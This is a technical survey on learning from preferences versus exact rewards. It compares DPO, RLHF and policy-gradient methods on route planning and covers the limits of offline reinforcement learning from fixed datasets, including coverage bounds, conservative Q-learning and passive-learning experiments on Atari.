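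Wang and colleagues' learner works online. It chooses which rollouts to collect and can request repeated comparisons of any of them, which a company with one stored label per pair can't do. But a program with a known reward can generate labels from a known curve whose slope isn't too small, and the theorem shows that a learner that can request enough of these labels loses very little. In problems without randomness, even the slope condition is unnecessary in principle. Wang and colleagues note that in these problems, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every rival also has the highest reward.

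*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, and networks that can represent both the true reward and the best policy, the two methods perform equally well. If the policy network is too limited, RLHF finds the best policy that the network can represent, while DPO can end up with a worse one, and even collecting fresh pairs during training doesn't always close the gap. If the reward network is too limited, DPO does better, because RLHF optimises the wrong reward. With limited data, DPO can need many more labels than RLHF. In a constructed task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, DPO's error after $n$ labels is at least of order $d/n$, while reward learning can achieve an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is much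 smaller when $d$ is large and labels are few.

DPO's advantage in this comparison comes from errors in a learned reward model. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* finds something similar for simpler, linear models. When the model can't represent the reward, RLHF has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its own error by adjusting $\beta$. This reason for preferring DPO disappears when a program computes the reward exactly, because there is no learned reward model, but DPO's disadvantage from a limited policy network remains.

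## Fresh comparisons scored by an exact objective

Suppose the delivery company trains the planner on the planner's own tours instead of the stored file. In each round, the planner proposes many tours for the same addresses, a program measures their lengths, and training uses only which tour in each pair was shorter. The tours are as fresh as those a policy gradient method would use, and every label is correct. If this planner ends up worse than one trained on the lengths, the likely cause is that its training left them out.

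### Early tests on robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried something close to this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. During training, their system selected pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour for comparison. In some runs people compared the clips, and in others a program with access to the true reward always chose the clip that had earned more. As in RLHF, the comparisons trained a separate reward network, and the policy learned from that network's scores.

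On eight robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons from the program nearly matched training on the true reward, and 1,400 did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. With 3,300 comparisons, the policy matched or came close to training on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. It reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout.

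People's labels were usually a little less useful than the program's, but there were two exceptions. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided training better than the upright bonus in the hand-written reward. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People favoured any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their labels beat the one trained on the score. In both cases people added knowledge of the task, which a program that computes labels from the score can't do.

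In another experiment, closer to the company's problem, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward network the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, which they attributed to the rewards varying a lot in scale and so being hard to fit. On Atari, where they had already reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. So on the robot tasks, rescaling the exact rewards might have helped as much as replacing them with comparisons.

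### Ranking a planner's own tours

*Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* does without the reward network and trains a route planner directly on comparisons. For each set of addresses the planner samples a batch of tours, a program measures them, and each pair gets a label for the shorter one. For a pair with shorter tour $\tau_w$ and longer tour $\tau_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log\pi_\theta(\tau_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(\tau_l\mid x)]\big).$$

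This is the DPO loss without a reference policy. The derivation starts from a goal that rewards entropy, meaning variety in the tours the planner samples, and $\alpha$ is the strength of that reward. After each update, the planner samples new tours.

The main baseline is POMO, a neural route planner that builds one tour from each possible starting address and trains with REINFORCE, scoring each tour against the average length of them all. On problems with 100 addresses and one van, POMO's tours were 0.15% longer than those of an exact solver. Training the same network on comparisons cut this gap to 0.07%. With several trips and a limit on the van's load, the gap to the best conventional solver fell from 1.76% to 1.37%. Training was also faster, since 80 epochs on comparisons gave about the same quality as 200 epochs of REINFORCE. The paper also reports gains in factory scheduling and on tours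 of up to 10,000 addresses. With an older, weaker planner, REINFORCE stayed slightly ahead on the smallest problems.

Comparisons also make it easy to learn from tours that the planner didn't produce, whereas REINFORCE would need a correction to use them. In a final stage of training, a conventional local search made small improvements to the planner's tours, and the loss favoured each improved tour over its original. This cut the two gaps further, to 0.03% and 1.19%.

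A later paper from another group, *APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the planner. It compared the same two methods at 100 addresses. When the planner saw each map once, training on comparisons reduced the gap from 0.43% to 0.17% with one van, and from 0.92% to 0.68% with load limits. But people commonly give such a planner eight rotated or mirrored copies of the map and keep the best tour. The advantage then disappeared. With one van, POMO had a gap of 0.13% and the comparison-trained planner 0.15%, and with load limits both were at 0.28%. A company that can run eight attempts per map may gain nothing from switching to comparisons.

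### Do shrinking differences explain the gain?

A planner can learn more from being told which of two tours is shorter than from their exact lengths. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* attributes this to differences in reward that shrink as the planner improves. REINFORCE multiplies each tour's update by its advantage. Early in training the tours in a batch differ by kilometres, and later by metres, so the updates become tiny and the planner stops improving. A label for the shorter tour doesn't shrink, and it stays the same if someone switches from kilometres to miles or adds a constant to every length.

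GRPO also removes the scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. The table shows what each method would do with four tours. The last column gives the number of comparisons each tour wins minus the number it loses.

| Lengths of four tours (km) | Advantage in REINFORCE | Advantage in GRPO | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 42, 44, 50 | +4, +2, 0, −6 | +1.07, +0.53, 0, −1.60 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |
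| 40.00, 40.02, 40.04, 40.10 | +0.04, +0.02, 0, −0.06 | +1.07, +0.53, 0, −1.60 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |
| 40.00, 40.02, 40.04, 50.00 | +2.52, +2.50, +2.48, −7.49 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.57, −1.73 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |

Every gap shrinks by a factor of 100 from the first row to the second. REINFORCE's advantages shrink with them, while GRPO's don't change. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, which partly offsets any shrinkage that affects all problems equally. The shrinking signal is therefore a good reason to avoid using raw lengths, but not to discard the lengths entirely.

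The comparison loss weights each tour roughly by its wins minus its losses. A pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(-\alpha d)$, where $d$ is the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, and the paper set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for the single van. If the winner is already seven times as likely as the loser, the weight is still about 0.48, compared with 0.50 for two equally likely tours, so nearly all pairs have similar weights. For the problem with load limits, the paper replaced the sigmoid with an exponential. The loss is then linear in the log-probabilities, every pair has exactly the same weight, and $\alpha$ only changes the size of the step. This version is a policy gradient that uses ranks in place of lengths, and it reduced the gap from 1.76% to 1.37%.

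Comparisons help even a planner that already normalises its rewards, which suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. *Pointerformer* (2023) centres the tour lengths for each problem and divides them by their spread, because tour lengths varied so much between problems that plain REINFORCE had trouble converging. Comparisons still reduced its gap from 0.15% to 0.06% at 100 addresses.

One possible reason appears in the third row of the table, where a single bad tour of 50 kilometres inflates the standard deviation and GRPO then gives the three good tours almost identical advantages. Ranks still separate those tours, and late in training such small differences are all that the planner has left to learn. Entropy is another possible reason. In the paper, tours were more varied early in training with the comparison loss, and more variety could help the planner find better tours whatever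 signal it learns from. The Pointerformer result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### When the gaps vary widely

A planner that must visit every address produces tours of fairly similar length, so ranking them loses little information. Scores differ much more when the planner also chooses which stops to serve. In the orienteering problem, each stop carries a prize and the van has a limited range, so a bad early choice can put most of the prizes out of reach. In the knapsack problem, the program tries to pick the items with the highest total value that fit under a weight limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested comparisons on problems of this kind in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*.

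They start from a useful identity. If $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are two independent attempts by the current policy at the same problem, with rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, then the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r_i-r_j)\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_j))\big].$$

So an ordinary policy gradient can also be written as a sum of comparisons, each weighted by the difference in reward. Plain preference training pushes in the same directions but ignores the size of the difference. Zhang and colleagues put some of it back by multiplying the loss for each pair by

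$$\omega=1+\lambda\,\frac{r_w-r_l}{\bar\Delta},$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and worse attempts and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the batch. For orienteering they set $\lambda=0.5$. A near tie then has a weight of about 1, an average pair 1.5, and a pair with four times the average gap 3.

The networks were trained on problems of one size and tested on much larger ones. The table shows how far the networks fell short of a conventional solver, and a negative number means the network did better.

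| Problem | Plain preferences | Policy gradient (POMO) | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering, 100 stops (training size) | −0.38% | −0.05% | −0.46% |
| Orienteering, 1,000 stops | 64% | 31% | 14% |
| Knapsack, 200 items (training size) | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Knapsack, 2,000 items | 56% | 9% | 3% |

At the training size, plain preferences did slightly better than the policy gradient, as they had on ordinary routes, but their performance collapsed on the larger problems. The orienteering comparison is more reliable than the knapsack one because Zhang and colleagues trained all three orienteering networks themselves. For the knapsack, they used a POMO model released by its original developers, so its training may have differed in other ways.

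The training curves hint at what went wrong. On orienteering with 100 stops, the best attempt in each batch was about equally good with plain and weighted preferences, but with plain preferences the average attempt fluctuated erratically in quality throughout training. A score based on the best of many attempts hides this, and the policy may have been less sound than its results at the training size suggested.

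The collapse also occurs on ordinary routes with load limits, where the planner doesn't choose its stops. After training at 100 addresses, as before, the gap at 1,000 addresses was 46% for plain preferences, 38% for weighted pairs and 23% for POMO. POMO was again a released model, trained for 30,500 epochs against 4,000 for the others, so its lead is weak evidence about the signal. Weighting doesn't always help. In a version of the problem with random prizes and 500 stops, the gap was 27.7% for weighted pairs and 27.4% for plain preferences.

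Other evidence shows that planners trained on plain preferences can transfer to larger maps. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* retrained ELG, a planner designed to handle unfamiliar maps, and tested it on a public library of routing problems with up to 1,000 customers. The average gap was 5.94% when ELG was trained on comparisons and 6.03% when it was trained with REINFORCE. The network's design evidently matters a great deal for transfer, perhaps more than the training signal does.

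### How much of the improvement comes from the gaps

Zhang and colleagues changed the weight, and their final loss also trains every pair towards the worse attempt, with a weight of 1, to stop the probabilities from drifting apart without limit. Favouring the better attempt with weight $\omega$ and the worse one with weight 1 has the same effect as a soft label that gives the better attempt a probability of $\omega/(1+\omega)$, so the ratio between the two attempts' probabilities has a finite target. If the tours of 40, 42, 44 and 50 kilometres are the whole batch, the average gap is 5.3 kilometres, and the label is 54% for 40 against 42 and 66% for 40 against 50.

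The extra term also changes how the method weights two equally likely attempts. The constant 1 in $\omega$ cancels against the 1 in the other direction, which leaves a push proportional to the difference in reward. The policy gradient weights the pair the same way, apart from the division by the average gap, so the finished method is much closer to a normalised policy gradient than its name suggests. In a short test on orienteering with 100 stops, the best attempts collected prizes worth 32.2 with the weights alone and 32.8 with the extra term. The improvement could come from the more proportional push or from the limit on the probabilities, and the test doesn't separate them.

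Yang and colleagues tested whether training on differences in length helps a planner on ordinary routes. With 100 addresses, a planner trained on plain labels had a gap of 0.59%, and adding the length differences to the loss reduced it to 0.36%. But their planner trained with the earlier preference method, which also uses plain labels, had a gap of only 0.17%. Changing the training method therefore made a larger difference (0.42 percentage points) than adding the lengths (0.23 points).

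A company with a cheap simulator can also avoid the worst failures by training on problems of the size it faces. After further training on problems with 1,000 stops, Zhang and colleagues' weighted planner went from 14% behind the conventional orienteering solver to nearly 5% ahead of it.

For a van that always visits fifty addresses, withholding the tour lengths should do little harm, and may even help, as long as the planner keeps comparing its own new tours. This evidence comes from problems where the same tour always has the same length, so it doesn't rule out the danger of luck deciding the labels. The company still has no good reason to discard the lengths, since it can try ranks, normalised lengths or a mixture with almost no extra effort. If a planner trained on the company's old file turned out much worse than one trained online at the same size, the first thing to check would be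 the file's fixed set of tours.

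## Why a fixed dataset limits what can be learned

Suppose the delivery company restores the exact reward for every attempt in its old file but still can't add new attempts. If a policy trained on that file is worse than one trained online, the cause must be the data. Driving time illustrates the problem better than tour length, which a program can calculate even for a tour nobody has driven. The company's logs cover years of driving and record which roads its drivers took and how many minutes each stretch lasted, but they contain nothing about the roads the drivers never took.

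### Distribution shift

A policy trained on these logs will meet different situations from those in the logs, or the same ones in different proportions. Levine and colleagues call this distributional shift and count it among the central challenges of offline reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy copies the drivers and matches their choices at 99% of junctions. Over 50 junctions, it would have a 39% chance of leaving their usual route at least once. It may then be on streets with few logged examples, where further mistakes are more likely. An online learner makes the same wrong turns during training, but it collects data on those streets and can learn how to get back.

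The company wants a policy that beats the drivers, so copying them more accurately doesn't solve this problem. A better policy has to choose some actions more often than the drivers did, but the logs contain the least data on actions the drivers rarely chose.

### How errors about untried actions spread

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning, estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. Its data are single steps, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each step, the program computes a target

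$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and trains the network to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$. The policy then picks the action with the highest $Q$.

The problem is the maximum, which is taken over all the actions available in $s'$, including those that never appear in the data. The network estimates a value for every action, but the data can't correct its estimates for the untried ones. Suppose the logs contain only one of the ten roads out of a junction, and all ten would really take 30 minutes to reach the depot. If the network's estimates for the other nine scatter around 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, the shortest of them will average about 22.6 minutes. Q-learning uses that estimate, so it underestimates the travel time from the junction by about 7.4 minutes on average.

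The error then moves backwards along the route. At the previous junction, the target for the logged road includes the 22.6 minutes, so a road that the company has timed accurately also looks 7.4 minutes too fast. If the estimates for the untried roads there scatter around this wrong figure, taking the best one adds another 7.4 minutes. By the fourth junction, the estimate is about 30 minutes too short. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an online learner corrects such errors by trying the action and observing its value. They also note that only untried actions cause these errors during training, because the method never needs a value for a state outside the data. Unfamiliar states become a problem when the policy is used.

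More data of the same kind may not help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a 1996 result showing that estimates of a fixed policy's value, made by repeated regression on targets like these, can diverge even with infinite data and a model that can represent the correct values exactly. Each round fits targets built from the previous round's estimates, and the model may be unable to represent those intermediate targets. A larger network doesn't reliably fix this, since it can also produce a wider range of intermediate targets. An alternative is to measure directly how much a value function violates the equation behind the targets. When outcomes are random, an unbiased measurement needs two independent outcomes of the same action from the same state. A simulator with resets can supply the second outcome, but a log of real drives usually has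 only one.

### Pessimism

Most remedies make the learner pessimistic about whatever the data don't show. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 trips by route A, averaging 30 minutes, and two trips by route B, averaging 24. Single trips vary with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, so two standard errors are 0.5 minutes for A and 11.3 for B. A cautious planner adds these margins to the averages, compares 30.5 minutes for A with 35.3 for B, and chooses A. Jiang and Xie justify this caution by showing that, as long as the margins of error hold, the chosen route is worse than any other route by no more than the amount by which the planner underrated that other route. A planner that trusts the averages can lose much more, because a single badly measured route can mislead it.

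Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, brings this caution into the training of $Q$. For a problem with a list of possible actions, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

In the first part, the logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers whichever action estimates are currently highest. The term after the minus sign raises the estimates for actions in the data. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The second part is ordinary Q-learning.

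Each training iteration draws a batch of stored steps, computes the targets $y$ and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, it also trains a separate policy network to choose actions with high $Q$. Training never calls a simulator. The change adds about 20 lines of code to standard methods.

Suppose the drivers at a junction always chose road 1, which takes 30 minutes, and the network estimates that road 2 takes 27. With times measured in minutes, the penalty pushes each road's estimate in proportion to the difference between the road's share of $e^{Q}$ and its share of the data. Road 2 has 95% of $e^{Q}$ but none of the data, so its estimate gets a strong push towards longer times. Road 1 gets an equal push towards shorter times, but the squared error keeps its estimate near 30 minutes. When the estimate for road 2 reaches 33 minutes,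 its share of $e^{Q}$ is down to 5% and the push is almost gone. The planner now chooses road 1. It would do so even if road 2 really took 20 minutes, and nothing in the fixed data would show that this was a mistake.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy in this kind of training is at most its true value. The $\alpha$ needed gets smaller as the data grow. They also show that a closely related version of the loss amounts to maximising the return in a model of the world built from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the policy that collected them. In each state the penalty is proportional to

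$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

This sum is 1 if the new policy always takes an action that the drivers took half the time, and 99 if they took it 1% of the time. With high probability, the resulting policy is at most slightly worse than the one that collected the data, and the bound on how much worse shrinks as the number of examples per state grows.

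Implicit Q-learning avoids untried actions altogether. It estimates the value of a state from logged actions only, using a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates, for example nine times as much. If drivers at a junction chose equally often between roads that take 20 and 40 minutes, the average is 30 minutes, but the ninefold weighting gives 22, close to the time on the faster road. The method uses this value in place of the maximum in the target $y$. Finally, it trains a policy to copy the logged actions, with much more weight on those that did better than the state's value.

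Too much pessimism keeps the learned policy close to the one that collected the data (the behaviour policy), even where the data would support something better. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this by building targets from several consecutive logged steps instead of one. This draws the estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy, which provides some of the caution without an extra penalty. They prove that their policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy and give near-optimality guarantees, which they say earlier conservative methods could not provide.

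### Coverage and what it guarantees

Whether a dataset supports a given policy depends on how often the data contain what that policy would do. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $d^D(s,a)$ for the share of the dataset made up of that state and action. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

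$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

A high $C_\pi$ means that the data cover the policy poorly. A value of 1 means that the data match the policy exactly. If the policy takes some action 100 times as often as it appears in the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 100. If the policy ever takes an action that is missing from the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

Jiang and Xie give the standard guarantee for a pessimistic learner. With $n$ stored steps, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

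$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-K\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$$

for any policy $\pi$ that the learner considers. The factor $K$ is the same for all these policies. It is proportional to the largest possible return and to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it grows only slowly with the number of policies and value functions under consideration. Four times as much data halves the error. A policy with 100 times the coverage coefficient needs 100 times as much data for the same bound.

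The theorem guarantees only that the learned policy is competitive with the best policy that the data cover well, so the learned policy may be poor if the data cover no good policy. If the optimal policy needs a road that is missing from the logs, its coefficient is infinite and the bound does not limit how far short of the optimum the planner can fall. Without pessimism the guarantee is weaker, because the standard bound then contains the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, including bad policies that a few lucky estimates might make look good.

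The theorem also describes an idealised method. For every candidate policy, it keeps all the value functions that fit the data reasonably well and scores the policy by the lowest value they assign it. This is infeasible for large networks, and Jiang and Xie explain that parts of the proof do not hold for the practical versions. The learner must also be able to represent the true value of every candidate policy, and must satisfy a stronger condition for the policy it competes with.

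Coverage is measured step by step, so the learner can combine parts of different attempts. If one driver is quick from the depot to the bridge and another is quick from the bridge onwards, the data cover a policy that is quick all the way, although nobody drove that whole route. Jiang and Xie compare this with estimating a policy's return by reweighting whole attempts. In a problem with one state, two actions and 20 steps, data from random choices have a coverage coefficient of 2 for a policy that always takes the first action. But only about one attempt in a million matches that policy throughout, which makes estimates from reweighting whole attempts much less reliable.

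### A lock with twenty choices

Combining parts of different attempts doesn't help when random behaviour never reaches the later steps. Consider a lock that requires 20 two-way choices in the right order, where a wrong choice ends the attempt. Random choices open it once in every $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ attempts on average. In a log of 1,000 random attempts, only about one gets the first ten choices right. A learner can work out roughly the first half of the sequence from this log, but no method can recover the rest because the log contains no information about it.

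An online learner that receives a reward at each correct step opens the lock in at most 21 attempts, and in 11 on average. On each attempt, it repeats the choices already found to be correct and guesses the next one. A wrong guess ends the attempt but shows that the other choice is correct, so the learner can fail at most 20 times. It does better than the random log because each attempt builds on the earlier ones, while most attempts in the log end within the first two or three choices.

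If the only reward comes when the lock opens, random online search does as badly as learning from the logs. Nearly every attempt earns zero, so all the advantages in a policy gradient method are zero and the policy doesn't change. Turning the rewards into preferences wouldn't help, because nearly every pair would be a tie between two failures. One demonstration would solve the problem immediately. A learner that treats getting further as a kind of success would still open the lock in 21 attempts, but it would be using information beyond the reward.

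| Source of data | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Log of random attempts | 1,048,576 on average |
| Log from someone who makes each choice correctly 90% of the time | 8 on average |
| Online learning, with a reward at each correct step | At most 21 |
| Random online search, with a reward only at the end | 1,048,576 on average |
| One demonstration | 1 |

The log in the second row comes from someone who is right 90% of the time at each step and opens the lock in 12% of attempts. Measured at the last step, this log's coverage coefficient for the perfect policy is about 8, compared with more than a million for the random log. A fixed dataset can therefore be better than online search if somebody competent produced it.

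### How bad fixed data can be

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the lock is typical of the worst case. They suppose that someone must choose the policy that collects the data before knowing anything about the problem, and can't revise it as results come in. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and attempts of $H$ steps, even the best such choice needs a number of attempts of at least the order of

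$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The lock has 20 steps and 21 states, counting the one that ends an attempt, so the top of the fraction is $2^{20}$. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best data-collecting policy in this worst case. The exponential growth disappears if either the number of states or the number of steps is small.

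Xiao and colleagues show that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take exponentially many attempts, even when the data come from a policy already within $2\varepsilon$. The improvement may require a sequence of choices that the data-collecting policy almost never makes. They also observe that encouraging results for offline methods nearly always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, like the 90% log in the table, and consider such data unrealistic.

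This difficulty arises because the data-collecting policy fails to reach the later states. If a simulator can start in any state, the dataset can include every state and action, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. For the lock, a dataset fixed before learning starts needs only 20 single choices, one at each position, because seeing whether a choice ends the attempt reveals which choice is correct.

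A well-planned dataset is no longer enough when there are too many states and actions to list. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gives the batch learner the best dataset anyone could choose in advance, with the exact reward and transition probabilities at every point in it. Episodes have no fixed length, and the optimal values are a linear function of known features. The learner can take a safe action worth ½ or choose a direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Every direction yields nothing except, possibly, those in one small region whose location the learner doesn't know.

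The transition probabilities depend on how close the chosen direction is to the region, so an online learner can use them to find the region and then test it, which takes only $d+1$ policies. A batch learner's queries must cover every place the region could be, and the number of places grows exponentially with $d$. With $d=20$ and $\gamma=0.99$, Zanette's formula gives more than 70 billion queries for the batch learner, while the online learner needs 21 policies. This result applies only to attempts without a fixed length, because if the number of steps is fixed, a modest dataset chosen in advance solves the problem under the same assumptions.

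### What a known reward repairs

Both lower bounds, in their basic form, depend on the learner not knowing part of the reward function. Zanette's learner sees rewards only at the points in the dataset. If it could compute the reward everywhere, it would find the special region without collecting any data. In the deterministic version of the lock that Xiao and colleagues use, the unknown is whether opening the lock brings a gain or a loss, and knowing the reward function removes that uncertainty too.

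But Xiao and colleagues note that random transitions can have the same effect. Suppose the last step leads to a good state worth +1 or a bad state worth −1, and the learner knows both values but not the probability of reaching each state. It still needs data from the last step to learn those probabilities, and attempts that choose actions at random still reach that step about once in a million.

A known reward is useful for rescoring old data. If the company decides to avoid toll roads, a program can rescore every drive in the logs under the new rule. It can also fill in missing scores and correct wrong ones. It can't fill in missing outcomes, such as how long a drive would have taken on a road that nobody used. Missing rewards are usually easier to fill in than missing outcomes, even when the reward function is unknown. Jiang and Xie treat the reward as known in part of their analysis because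 learning it is an ordinary regression problem, and Xiao and colleagues note that estimating it takes less data than estimating the transitions.

For tour lengths neither gap exists, since a program can supply the outcomes as well as the scores.

### When only the good answers are missing

A language model is in nearly the same position as the planner, because adding a token to a text has a known result. The transitions don't have to be learned from data, but a dataset of answers can still lack good ones. It also offers fewer chances to combine parts of attempts than the driving logs do, because the state is the whole text so far and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jiang and Xie use a branching tree of this kind as an example where no dataset covers all policies well. With $A$ choices at each of $H$ steps, any dataset leaves some policy with a coefficient of at least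 $A^H$. A network can still learn from similarities between answers, but the data don't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

Song, Swamy and colleagues examine what this means for DPO in *The Importance of Online Data*. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Suppose the dataset only compares A with B. With Bradley-Terry labels and $\beta=0.5$, DPO learns to make A 1.22 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 has this ratio and an expected reward of 0.955. A policy with probabilities of 0.055, 0.045 and 0.90 has the same ratio, and therefore the same loss, but its expected reward is less than 0.1. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the answers in each pair, so it can't prevent probability from moving to an answer absent from the data.

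Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if DPO's implicit rewards are almost exactly right, in absolute terms, on the answers the reference policy produces. Suppose they are too low by only 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$. Those answers then have a total probability of about 90%, and the remaining 10% goes to answers the reference policy never gives. This makes both the KL divergence from the reference policy and the loss on the penalised goal infinite. DPO's formula contains a KL penalty, but training on stored pairs applies it only to the answers in the data.

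To rule this out, DPO needs a condition that Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means that no policy can make any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Their bound on DPO's shortfall is then proportional to $C$ times the root-mean-square error of its implicit reward. But $C$ must be at least the number of possible answers, because one possible policy always gives the answer that the reference policy is least likely to give. For a van with fifty addresses, that number is about $3\times10^{64}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice unless the network's structure helps.

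Online RLHF needs less coverage because it samples from the current policy during training, so it can measure the KL divergence on the answers that policy produces. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, and coverage matters only for policies within that distance. The improvement may be modest, because the KL divergence is a weak constraint on individual answers. A policy with a divergence of only 1 can produce, 10% of the time, an answer that the reference policy produces less than twice in a million attempts. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 20.

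When a program computes the reward exactly, the bound for online RLHF falls to zero, because it is proportional to the reward model's error. An online method that fully optimises the penalised goal therefore reaches its best policy whatever the old dataset covered. DPO doesn't get the same benefit, because its error comes from fitting the policy to stored pairs. Full optimisation is a large assumption, though. If the model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, a batch of 64 will almost never contain one, and online training, like the random search for the lock, will rarely find a reward to learn from.

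Moving probability to answers absent from the data can also be useful. Song and colleagues show that if rewards and policies depend on shared features of the answers, and the data vary enough in those features, DPO can make the best answer more likely even if it never appeared in the data, while making every answer in the data less likely. Similarly, a planner could learn from many mediocre tours that crossing routes are wasteful, and then produce a better tour than any in the data. If the planner can't learn from the data what makes a tour good, training may move probability to bad tours instead.

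Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers from the current policy. These answers don't need labels or scores because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the current and reference policies. In a test on summarising posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory doesn't explain all the benefits of online training.

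HyPO needs neither a reward model nor PPO's second network. This saving matters when the rewards come from people, but it is much smaller when a program can score an answer with very little compute. A developer who runs HyPO on such a problem would already be generating fresh answers but not using their scores.

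## Experiments in games, robot simulators and driving simulators

Atari games have an exact score, and an emulator can produce new play with little computation, so the games suit a direct test of how much a learner loses when it can't choose its own data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) gave two learners the same stream of play and rewards, but let only one of them choose the actions. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same scenes while only one controlled the movement. Only the animals that controlled the movement learned to see properly.

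### Two learners and one stream of play

Both learners used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. The active learner played the game, stored its latest million steps and trained on random batches of them. The passive learner trained on the same batches in the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. The two networks had the same design but different random starting values. Training ran for 200 million steps on each of 57 games.

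The passive learner usually failed to learn to play well, even though the active learner did so from the same data. The main exceptions were easy games such as Pong, where few mistakes are irreversible. The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active learner normally took, but their values for other actions differed much more. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

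The data, rewards, network design and training rule were all the same, so this is one of the few experiments that vary almost nothing except which agent chose the actions.

### Why watching was not enough

Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much it mattered that errors spread from one Q-learning estimate to another. They trained the passive network on targets that the active network had computed. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive network still played badly in all but the easiest games, so the spread of errors made the problem worse but wasn't its main cause.

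In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent until it had a good policy, froze it, and made a copy that went on learning from the frozen agent's play. Although the copy started with the same policy that produced the data and kept receiving new data, its play rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy only had to predict the returns that the frozen agent actually earned, which involves no estimated targets, even though its predictions became more accurate.

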